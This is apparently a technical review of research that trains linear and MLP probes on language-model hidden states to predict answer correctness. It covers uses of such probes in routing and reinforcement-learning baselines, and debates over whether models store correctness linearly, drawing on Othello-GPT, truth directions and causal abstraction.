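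Their results fit this interpretation. They built a probe from one Transformer block that reads up to 64 sampled answers to a question together, including how many of them agree. On AIME problems, its Brier score was about half that of an MLP with one hidden layer that read each answer separately. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, it chose a correct answer from 64 samples 58.7% of the time, versus 55.2% for the best method that scored answers one by one. Agreement between answers adds information about which one is right, which could explain the improvement in both Brier score and answer selection.

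The same Transformer block did not help when it read only one answer at a time. Its Brier scores were similar to the MLP's or worse, and it did worse at early stopping. Kim and colleagues measured each probe's trade-off between accuracy and tokens on AIME by the area under a curve, where higher is better. With "Wait" marking where to check for an intermediate answer, the MLP scored 1,024 and the single-answer Transformer 955. With two other marker words, the MLP led by 6 and 16. Reading all 16 sampled answers together raised the Transformer's score to 1,078. Kim and colleagues did not test a linear probe.

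### Choosing a model for each question

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* tests its probes in a router, a system that sends each question to one of several models. The researchers gave the router five options: two models with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. For each option, a linear probe with Platt scaling predicted the chance of success before the model wrote anything. The router chose the option with the highest value of

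p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters.

On the 5,000 MATH test questions, the router got 92.1% right for $12.56. GPT-OSS-20B run at high effort on every question got 92.0% right for $40.00, so the router cost about 70% less. On AIME 2025, the router matched the high-effort accuracy of 93.3% at 37% lower cost.

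Much of the saving on MATH does not require a probe. Using medium effort on every question got 91.4% right for $11.78, which is also about 70% cheaper than high effort. With λ at 0.2, the router got 91.7% right for $10.35, so it was 0.3 points more accurate and cost 12% less. On AIME 2025, medium effort alone got 83.3% right for $0.49, and the router reached the same accuracy for $0.54.

A probe's AUROC is a poor guide to its value in a router. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks questions for one model, while the router compares models on one question, so difficulty that lowers every model's chances equally doesn't affect its choice. On AIME 2025, the high-effort probe ranked questions worse than chance, yet the router did well. It sent 53% of the questions to high effort and 43% to medium, and either choice was right for most of them.

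Poor calibration can also make a router choose the wrong model. Suppose a cheap model has a true chance of success of 0.80 and a cost of 0.1, an expensive model has a true chance of 0.92 and a cost of 1, and λ is 0.1. Subtracting λ times the cost from each chance gives values of 0.79 and 0.82, so the router should choose the expensive model. If the cheap model's probe is overconfident by 0.05, that model's estimated value rises to 0.84 and the router chooses it instead.

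A router with perfect predictions would have answered 95.7% of the MATH questions correctly for $6.37, so better probes could still help a lot. But *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports no router that uses its MLP probes, though it gives their AUROCs.

Predicting difficulty is also useless if the available remedy doesn't help with difficult questions. Kirin trained a probe to predict how many passes Ouro-RLTT needed to make through its layers for each question, and used the predictions to divide a fixed budget of passes among the questions. The probe did not clearly beat random assignment at any of 19 budgets. With two attempts per question, the model solved 38% of the 50 test questions with one pass, 84% with two and 80% with four, so even a perfect probe could have gained little by assigning more than two passes.

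### A baseline for reinforcement learning

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* compares linear and MLP probes for a less direct task. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to questions, each response receives a reward of 1 or 0, and training changes the model's weights to make rewarded responses more likely. Training is less noisy if the update uses the reward minus a baseline, an estimate of the model's average reward on that question. A correct answer then has a much larger effect on a hard question than on one the model nearly always gets right.

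The paper's method, POISE, uses a probe to estimate the baseline. The probe takes hidden states from the end of the question and the end of the reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty about each token. The researchers compared MLPs of different sizes on mathematics questions with ridge regression, a linear probe trained with a penalty on large weights. They report the average absolute error of the probes' estimates and their correlation with the model's measured success rate.

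| Probe | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.124 | 0.834 |
| 1 hidden layer of 512 units | 0.154 | 0.778 |
| 3 hidden layers of 512 units | 0.123 | 0.780 |
| 5 hidden layers of 512 units | 0.128 | 0.765 |
| 7 hidden layers of 512 units | 0.124 | 0.763 |
| 9 hidden layers of 512 units | 0.133 | 0.814 |
| 3 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 0.117 | 0.801 |
| 5 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 0.128 | 0.754 |

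The MLP with the lowest error and the MLP with the highest correlation are different networks, and no MLP matches the linear probe's correlation. Scores rise and fall irregularly with depth, which suggests that some of the differences come from random variation in training.

Neither measure is quite what the task needs. If V is the model's true chance of success on a question and b is the baseline, the average squared size of the update's reward term is

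V(1 − V) + (b − V)²

The first part is unavoidable, so a good baseline is one with a small mean squared error. A baseline with a lower mean absolute error can still have a higher mean squared error. For example, a baseline that is off by 0.12 on every question has a mean squared error of 0.014. One that is exact on 80% of questions and off by 0.55 on the rest has a lower mean absolute error, 0.11, but a mean squared error of 0.061.

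If a predictor's correlation with the target is r, its squared error is at least 1 − r² of the target's variance, however well its scale and offset fit. That minimum is 30% for the linear probe and 36% for the MLP with the lowest absolute error. The linear probe is probably close to its minimum, because ridge regression is trained to minimise squared error. The MLP may therefore be the worse baseline, despite its lower absolute error.

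No experiment tests this, because the researchers used the linear probe rather than an MLP in all of their reported POISE training runs. They point out that the linear probe takes less compute to refit, which matters because the probe has to keep up with the language model as it changes during training.

Any benefit from the better MLP would probably have been small. The main experiment compared POISE with a method that uses the reward of a second response to the same question as the baseline. For a question the model gets right half of the time, that baseline is always off by 0.5. Replacing it with the probe raised Qwen3-4B's average score on 17 benchmarks from 56.4 to 58.1. If such a large reduction in error adds 1.7 points, reducing the average error from 0.124 to 0.117 is unlikely to have a visible effect.

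Better predictions did accompany better test scores when the researchers changed the linear probe's inputs. The probe's correlation was 0.780 when it used only token uncertainty, 0.821 when it used only hidden states from the reasoning, and 0.834 when it used all its inputs. The corresponding trained models scored 46.3%, 48.7% and 50.1% on seven mathematics tests.

But in another POISE experiment, the version with the lower correlation produced the better model. POISE samples two responses to each question and uses the hidden states of one to set the baseline for the other. When the researchers instead set each response's baseline from its own hidden states, the trained model scored 40.7%. When they used only hidden states from the question, the correlation was 0.569 and the model scored 47.5%.

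A baseline biases training if it depends on the response whose reward it is subtracted from. In the extreme case, if a probe used as the baseline predicted each response's own reward perfectly, the reward minus the baseline would always be zero and the model would learn nothing. Validation cannot detect this bias because it measures only how accurate the predictions are, not which response's reward each one will be subtracted from.

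### The missing comparison

None of these six studies reports both validation scores and task results for a linear probe and a deeper one trained on the same hidden states. The POISE and router studies report validation scores for both kinds of probe but task results only for the linear one.

Reusing saved answers would fill this gap with the least computation. Researchers could train both probes on several sampled answers per question, recalibrate them on the same validation data, and report AUROC over all answers, AUROC within questions and the share of correct choices. Testing early stopping would require only the saved chains of reasoning and their intermediate answers. Testing the probes in POISE would require at least one new training run per probe, and several to distinguish a small difference from chance.

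## What the comparisons say about linear storage

When a linear probe performs as well as an MLP, researchers often conclude that the language model stores correctness linearly. That conclusion can mean four different things, and equal performance supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | What a tie between the probes adds |
|---|---|
| Correctness is linearly decodable | Little, since a good score from the linear probe is enough |
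| Correctness lies along one direction | Nothing |
| A nonlinear probe could extract nothing more | Some support, limited to that MLP design and amount of data |
| The model itself uses the direction the probe found | Nothing |

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a perfect probe doesn't show everywhere the information is stored or whether the model uses it. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, both equal to s, which is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A linear probe that reads only the first number classifies every answer correctly, and so does an MLP probe. But the second number holds the same information, and the model's later layers might use either number, both or neither.

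The linear representation hypothesis is similarly ambiguous. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) defines it as the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces, which can have any number of dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) describes an older, stricter version, in which every feature lies along a single line and a hidden state is a sum of a few such features.

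*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) sets out three further versions of the hypothesis, which concern pairs of texts that differ only in the concept of interest. In the first, the differences between paired hidden states all lie in a shared subspace. In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector to the hidden state can change the concept. The three versions coincide when angles and lengths are measured in a suitable way, but only a comparison of probes tests the second version directly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

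### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, reported what looked like a clear case of nonlinear storage. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board and flip the discs they enclose. The training data contained only lists of moves, but 99.99% of the moves the model predicted were legal.

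Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% for a linear probe on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% with the colour labels to 99.6% with the new ones, slightly above the 98.7% that an MLP reached with the colour labels.

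The colour labels have the same exclusive-or structure as the agreement labels that Bhandari and colleagues used. Let r be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when rt = +1. If the model stores r and t along separate directions and the two players' turns are equally common, black and white discs have the same average hidden state. A linear probe can then tell empty squares from occupied ones but can only guess the colour. About 53% of squares are empty, so its accuracy would be

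0.53 + 0.47 × ½ = 0.765

which is close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

Interventions had not revealed the mistake. Li and colleagues edited hidden states until their MLP probe reported a different board, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the new board. This showed that the model used information about the board, but not how it stored that information. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding one of their linear directions. After their edits, the predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 after the MLP-guided edits and 2.72 with no edit.

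A correctness label could mislead in the same way. Suppose a test mixes the questions "Which of these is a mammal?" and "Which of these is not a mammal?", and the model separately stores whether an option is a mammal and whether the question contains "not". An MLP would then predict correctness much better than a linear probe. If the researcher instead labelled each option by whether it was a mammal, the MLP's advantage would disappear, even though the hidden states were the same.

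In a physics example from Nanda and colleagues, a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly. Relabelling can be taken too far, since a researcher could define a label as whatever some direction happens to measure. The new Othello labels have independent support, because some of the model's attention heads attend only to one player's moves.

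Even an accurate set of linear probes can miss structure. Othello-GPT needs 192 directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these directions from shared parts. Their probe scores square s for state c as

score = rₛᵀ M(h) f_c

where rₛ is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for the state, and M turns the hidden state into a matrix using only weighted sums. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Once training has fixed r and f, each score is still a weighted sum of the hidden state, so the discovery concerns how the directions are related and not a nonlinear code.

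### Features with more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues found features that no single direction can capture. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the hidden states for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as counting forward from a given day.

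Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A circle qualifies because a point's horizontal position on it limits what its vertical position can be. But the circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace, and they say in a footnote that they regard such features as linear in that sense.

When the hidden states for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, a linear probe can read some labels, but others need an MLP. A two-class linear probe divides the circle with a straight line, so it can separate Saturday and Sunday, which are adjacent, from the other days. It cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because other days lie between them, but an MLP can.

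Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted the two truth directions described earlier, a general one (g) and one that reverses under negation (q). They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

h = m + τg + τp·q

where m is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

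This explains why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. On affirmative statements, the difference of means points along g + q. If a probe uses that direction, a negated statement's score, measured from the topic average, is

τ(g + q) · (g − q) = τ(|g|² − |q|²)

When g and q are equally long, the score carries no information about truth. When q is longer, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements fixes this, because q then cancels and the probe finds g. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from these two directions that reached 94% accuracy on simple statements, so the second dimension does not require a hidden layer.

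*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on average across 16 models, the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* finds that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that these directions change when the model is instructed to judge correctness.

An MLP can outperform a linear probe even when the model stores correctness linearly within each topic, if the direction differs between topics. Suppose questions come from four topics, and the model stores correctness for each along one of four directions at right angles to each other. Right answers average +1 and wrong answers −1 along their topic's direction, and every direction has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe for a single topic can read that topic's direction alone, which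 gives an AUROC of 0.92. A single linear probe for all four topics has to add the directions, which doubles the noise and lowers its AUROC to 0.76. An MLP that can identify the topic from the hidden state could come close to 0.92.

In this example, a linear probe can decode correctness, but correctness does not lie along one direction, and a nonlinear probe can extract more information about it. Calling it "linear" or "nonlinear" would be misleading without saying which of these claims is meant.

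### Answers the output layer cannot read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports cases in which an MLP seemed to find information that a direct readout missed. The study uses function vectors. A function vector is a model's average hidden state on prompts with worked examples minus its average on prompts without them. Adding this vector can make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt.

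Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models and checked, for each of the 72 combinations, whether the logit lens could read the right answer from the hidden states before any vector was added. The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and output layer to an earlier hidden state and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In 10 of the combinations, the function vector worked, but the right answer was among the lens's top ten tokens in less than 10% of cases, even at the best layer.

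An MLP with 1,024 hidden units recovered the answer in five of those ten combinations. The largest gain was in naming a word's first letter with Gemma 2 9B, where the right answer was in the top ten 91% of the time, up from 8%. As a control, the same MLP trained on shuffled labels got 35%. For the colours of objects, MLPs put the right answer in the top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but this isn't evidence that they read the colour from the hidden states. The controls did at least as well, because there are few common colours to choose from.

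Nadaf concludes that the models encoded the five recovered answers nonlinearly, but the comparison cannot establish this. The logit lens takes its weights from the output layer, so it may miss information that lies along a direction a trained linear probe could find. Rotating all the hidden states would not reduce a retrained linear probe's accuracy, but it could make the logit lens fail completely.

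A second readout, the tuned lens, corrected the scale and offset of each activation before applying the output layer. It could not correct a rotation either, and it was trained to predict the final hidden state rather than the answer. A linear probe trained on the same examples as the MLP would show how many of the five cases need a hidden layer.

### Removing a direction

Researchers often test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by deleting the probe's direction from the hidden states and letting the model continue. Lee, Seo and Lim deleted the difference of means, for example. A large drop in the model's accuracy is supposed to show that the model needed the information, and no drop is supposed to show that it didn't. This assumes that the deletion removes the information, which Jiang tested by training a new probe afterward. The tests used small models trained to track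 either the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd number of ones) or the current depth of nested brackets. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. For parity in Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after it.

In the example with two copies of s, deleting the first number disables the old probe, but the information remains in the second copy. The model's accuracy will collapse if its later layers read the first number and stay the same if they read the second.

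Jiang therefore deleted directions one at a time, training a new probe each time, until linear probes were near chance or the procedure reached a limit. For parity, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the small models' accuracy above chance. In Mamba-2, deleting an average of 66 of the 128 directions removed 97% of it, while deleting the same number of random directions removed none, so the model did depend on that part of its hidden state.

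The earlier result about equal class means suggests a gentler test for two classes: deleting the difference of means instead of a trained probe's direction. In the example, the difference of means gives both copies of s equal weight, so deleting it removes both. Deleting one direction would also damage unrelated information less than deleting 66 directions.

Either method may leave nonlinear information behind, as Jiang acknowledges. In one of four training runs of Mamba on parity, a new linear probe reached 51.4% accuracy after 23 directions were deleted, yet the model still solved the task. This is hard to explain because the directions were deleted at the last layer, where little computation remains.

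Jiang also compared linear probes with MLPs of 256 hidden units at the layers where the information became readable.

| Task | Model | Layer | Linear probe (%) | MLP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba | 3 | 99.79 | 99.96 |
| Parity | Transformer | 3 | 99.93 | 99.95 |
| Brackets | Mamba | 1 | 99.94 | 100.00 |
| Brackets | Transformer | 0 | 99.21 | 99.96 |

Jiang calls the improvement negligible, but scores this close to 100% leave an MLP almost no room to improve. In the last row, the MLP removes about 95% of the linear probe's errors. One layer earlier in Mamba, at layer 0, it led by 6.05 points on brackets. Jiang suggests that some information starts in a nonlinear form and becomes linear in later layers. If correctness behaves similarly, the result of a comparison could depend on the layer, and choosing the layer where the linear probe does best would make a tie more likely.

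### Whether an error signal can correct errors

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes for correctness on the hidden state at the end of a model's reasoning about mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.955 and an MLP 0.944 on 200 new problems, a difference within sampling error. They then tried to use the correctness signal to improve the model's answers.

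- **Steering:** They subtracted α(h · w)w from the hidden state, where w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. At α = 1 this deletes the direction, and at α = 8 it reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. Across two models and five strengths, accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- **Selection:** The probe picked the best of 12 answers. It was right on 62% of problems for the 3B model, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for the most common answer.
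- **Self-correction:** Asking the model to revise its answers lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking only when the answer really was wrong raised it by 1 point.
- **Patching:** They replaced hidden states with ones from a correct solution, or mixed the two. For the 3B model, replacement cut accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal mixture cut it to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal, meaning that it reflects the quality of the reasoning without affecting it. They may be right, but most of these experiments do not test this, because selection changes nothing inside the model. The probe was also much weaker at separating right from wrong answers to the same problem. On 18 problems with both right and wrong solutions, the average scores of the two groups differed by 0.55 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed.

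Patching changes far more than the error signal, because a hidden state also contains information about where the model is in its calculation. Inserting a state from another solution can therefore disrupt the reasoning even if the model uses the error signal. The samples also look very small. The reported accuracies are consistent with 23 problems for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which would be a gain of two problems.

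Steering is the only one of the four that isolates the probe's direction, and Jiang's results show that deleting one direction can leave the information in place. A model might also use an error signal to decide whether to check its work or how much confidence to express, without being able to repair the error with it. Deleting the signal would then change those behaviours without fixing the arithmetic.

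Evidence from simpler statements better supports a causal role. Marks and Tegmark intervened on hidden states and made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, according to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics. Difference-of-means directions affected the outputs more than directions from other probes, much as in Lee, Seo and Lim's small steering experiment. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which direction a model uses. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes an extreme case, a one-layer Othello model that represents the board linearly but whose moves do not depend on that representation.

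### Why a more flexible map proves less

Sutter and colleagues show the danger of using nonlinear interventions to capture information that linear ones might miss. They studied causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by checking that changes inside the network and the algorithm have matching effects.

The test starts with two inputs, A and B. A function called an alignment map translates each hidden state into new coordinates, some of which supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher copies those coordinates from B into A, translates the result back into a hidden state and runs the rest of the network. The test succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The map is usually a rotation, which assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace.

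Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that, at each layer, every possible output can be produced by some hidden state. A flexible enough map can then identify both inputs, compute the desired output and supply a hidden state that produces it, so the map does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

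This also happened in practice with sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must predict who receives it. With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights passed the test almost perfectly on new examples, although they could not do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only on a fully trained model.

If an MLP could control whether a model's answers are correct, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model stores correctness nonlinearly. This objection applies less to the edits to Othello-GPT, because Li and colleagues trained their MLP only to read the board, not to produce particular moves.

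Restricting the map to linear functions is not a complete safeguard, because some linear maps can join causally unrelated features into what looks like a single variable (*Parasite Features*, 2026). In one of the paper's examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. The risk was greater for maps that were not limited to rotations.

### The arguments for and against

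Tied probe scores are one of several reasons to think that language models store information linearly. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so every neuron can immediately use information stored along a direction. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this may be why linear representations emerge. Othello-GPT seemed to store information nonlinearly until researchers chose a better label for the probe to predict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained large language model was then known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly.

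One reply is that a layer also contains nonlinear units, so the model can use a nonlinear pattern with a little more computation. The research methods also partly explain the lack of known cases. Researchers have mostly searched with linear maps, which would miss a nonlinear variable, and unrestricted nonlinear maps find variables even in random networks. Convincing evidence would therefore be hard to obtain even if nonlinear variables were common.

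The main evidence against linear storage is that the MLP outperformed the linear probe when Bhandari and colleagues tested models on their own answers. Probe directions also change with the dataset, the task and the presence of a negation, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction for correctness.

Defenders of linear storage can answer that the exclusive-or labels may have produced the MLP's lead, and that several directions still form a linear subspace. But they would then have to give up the claim that correctness lies along one direction. They may also have to give up the claim that a nonlinear probe adds nothing, since choosing the right direction for each question is a nonlinear operation.

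Researchers could test this by training a separate linear probe for each topic or type of question and comparing these probes with one MLP trained on everything. If the linear probes matched the MLP, the hidden layer would probably be selecting among linear directions. If the MLP still did better, either the topics were too broad or the nonlinearity was within individual topics. Each linear probe would have less training data than the MLP, so the comparison would need enough examples of every topic.
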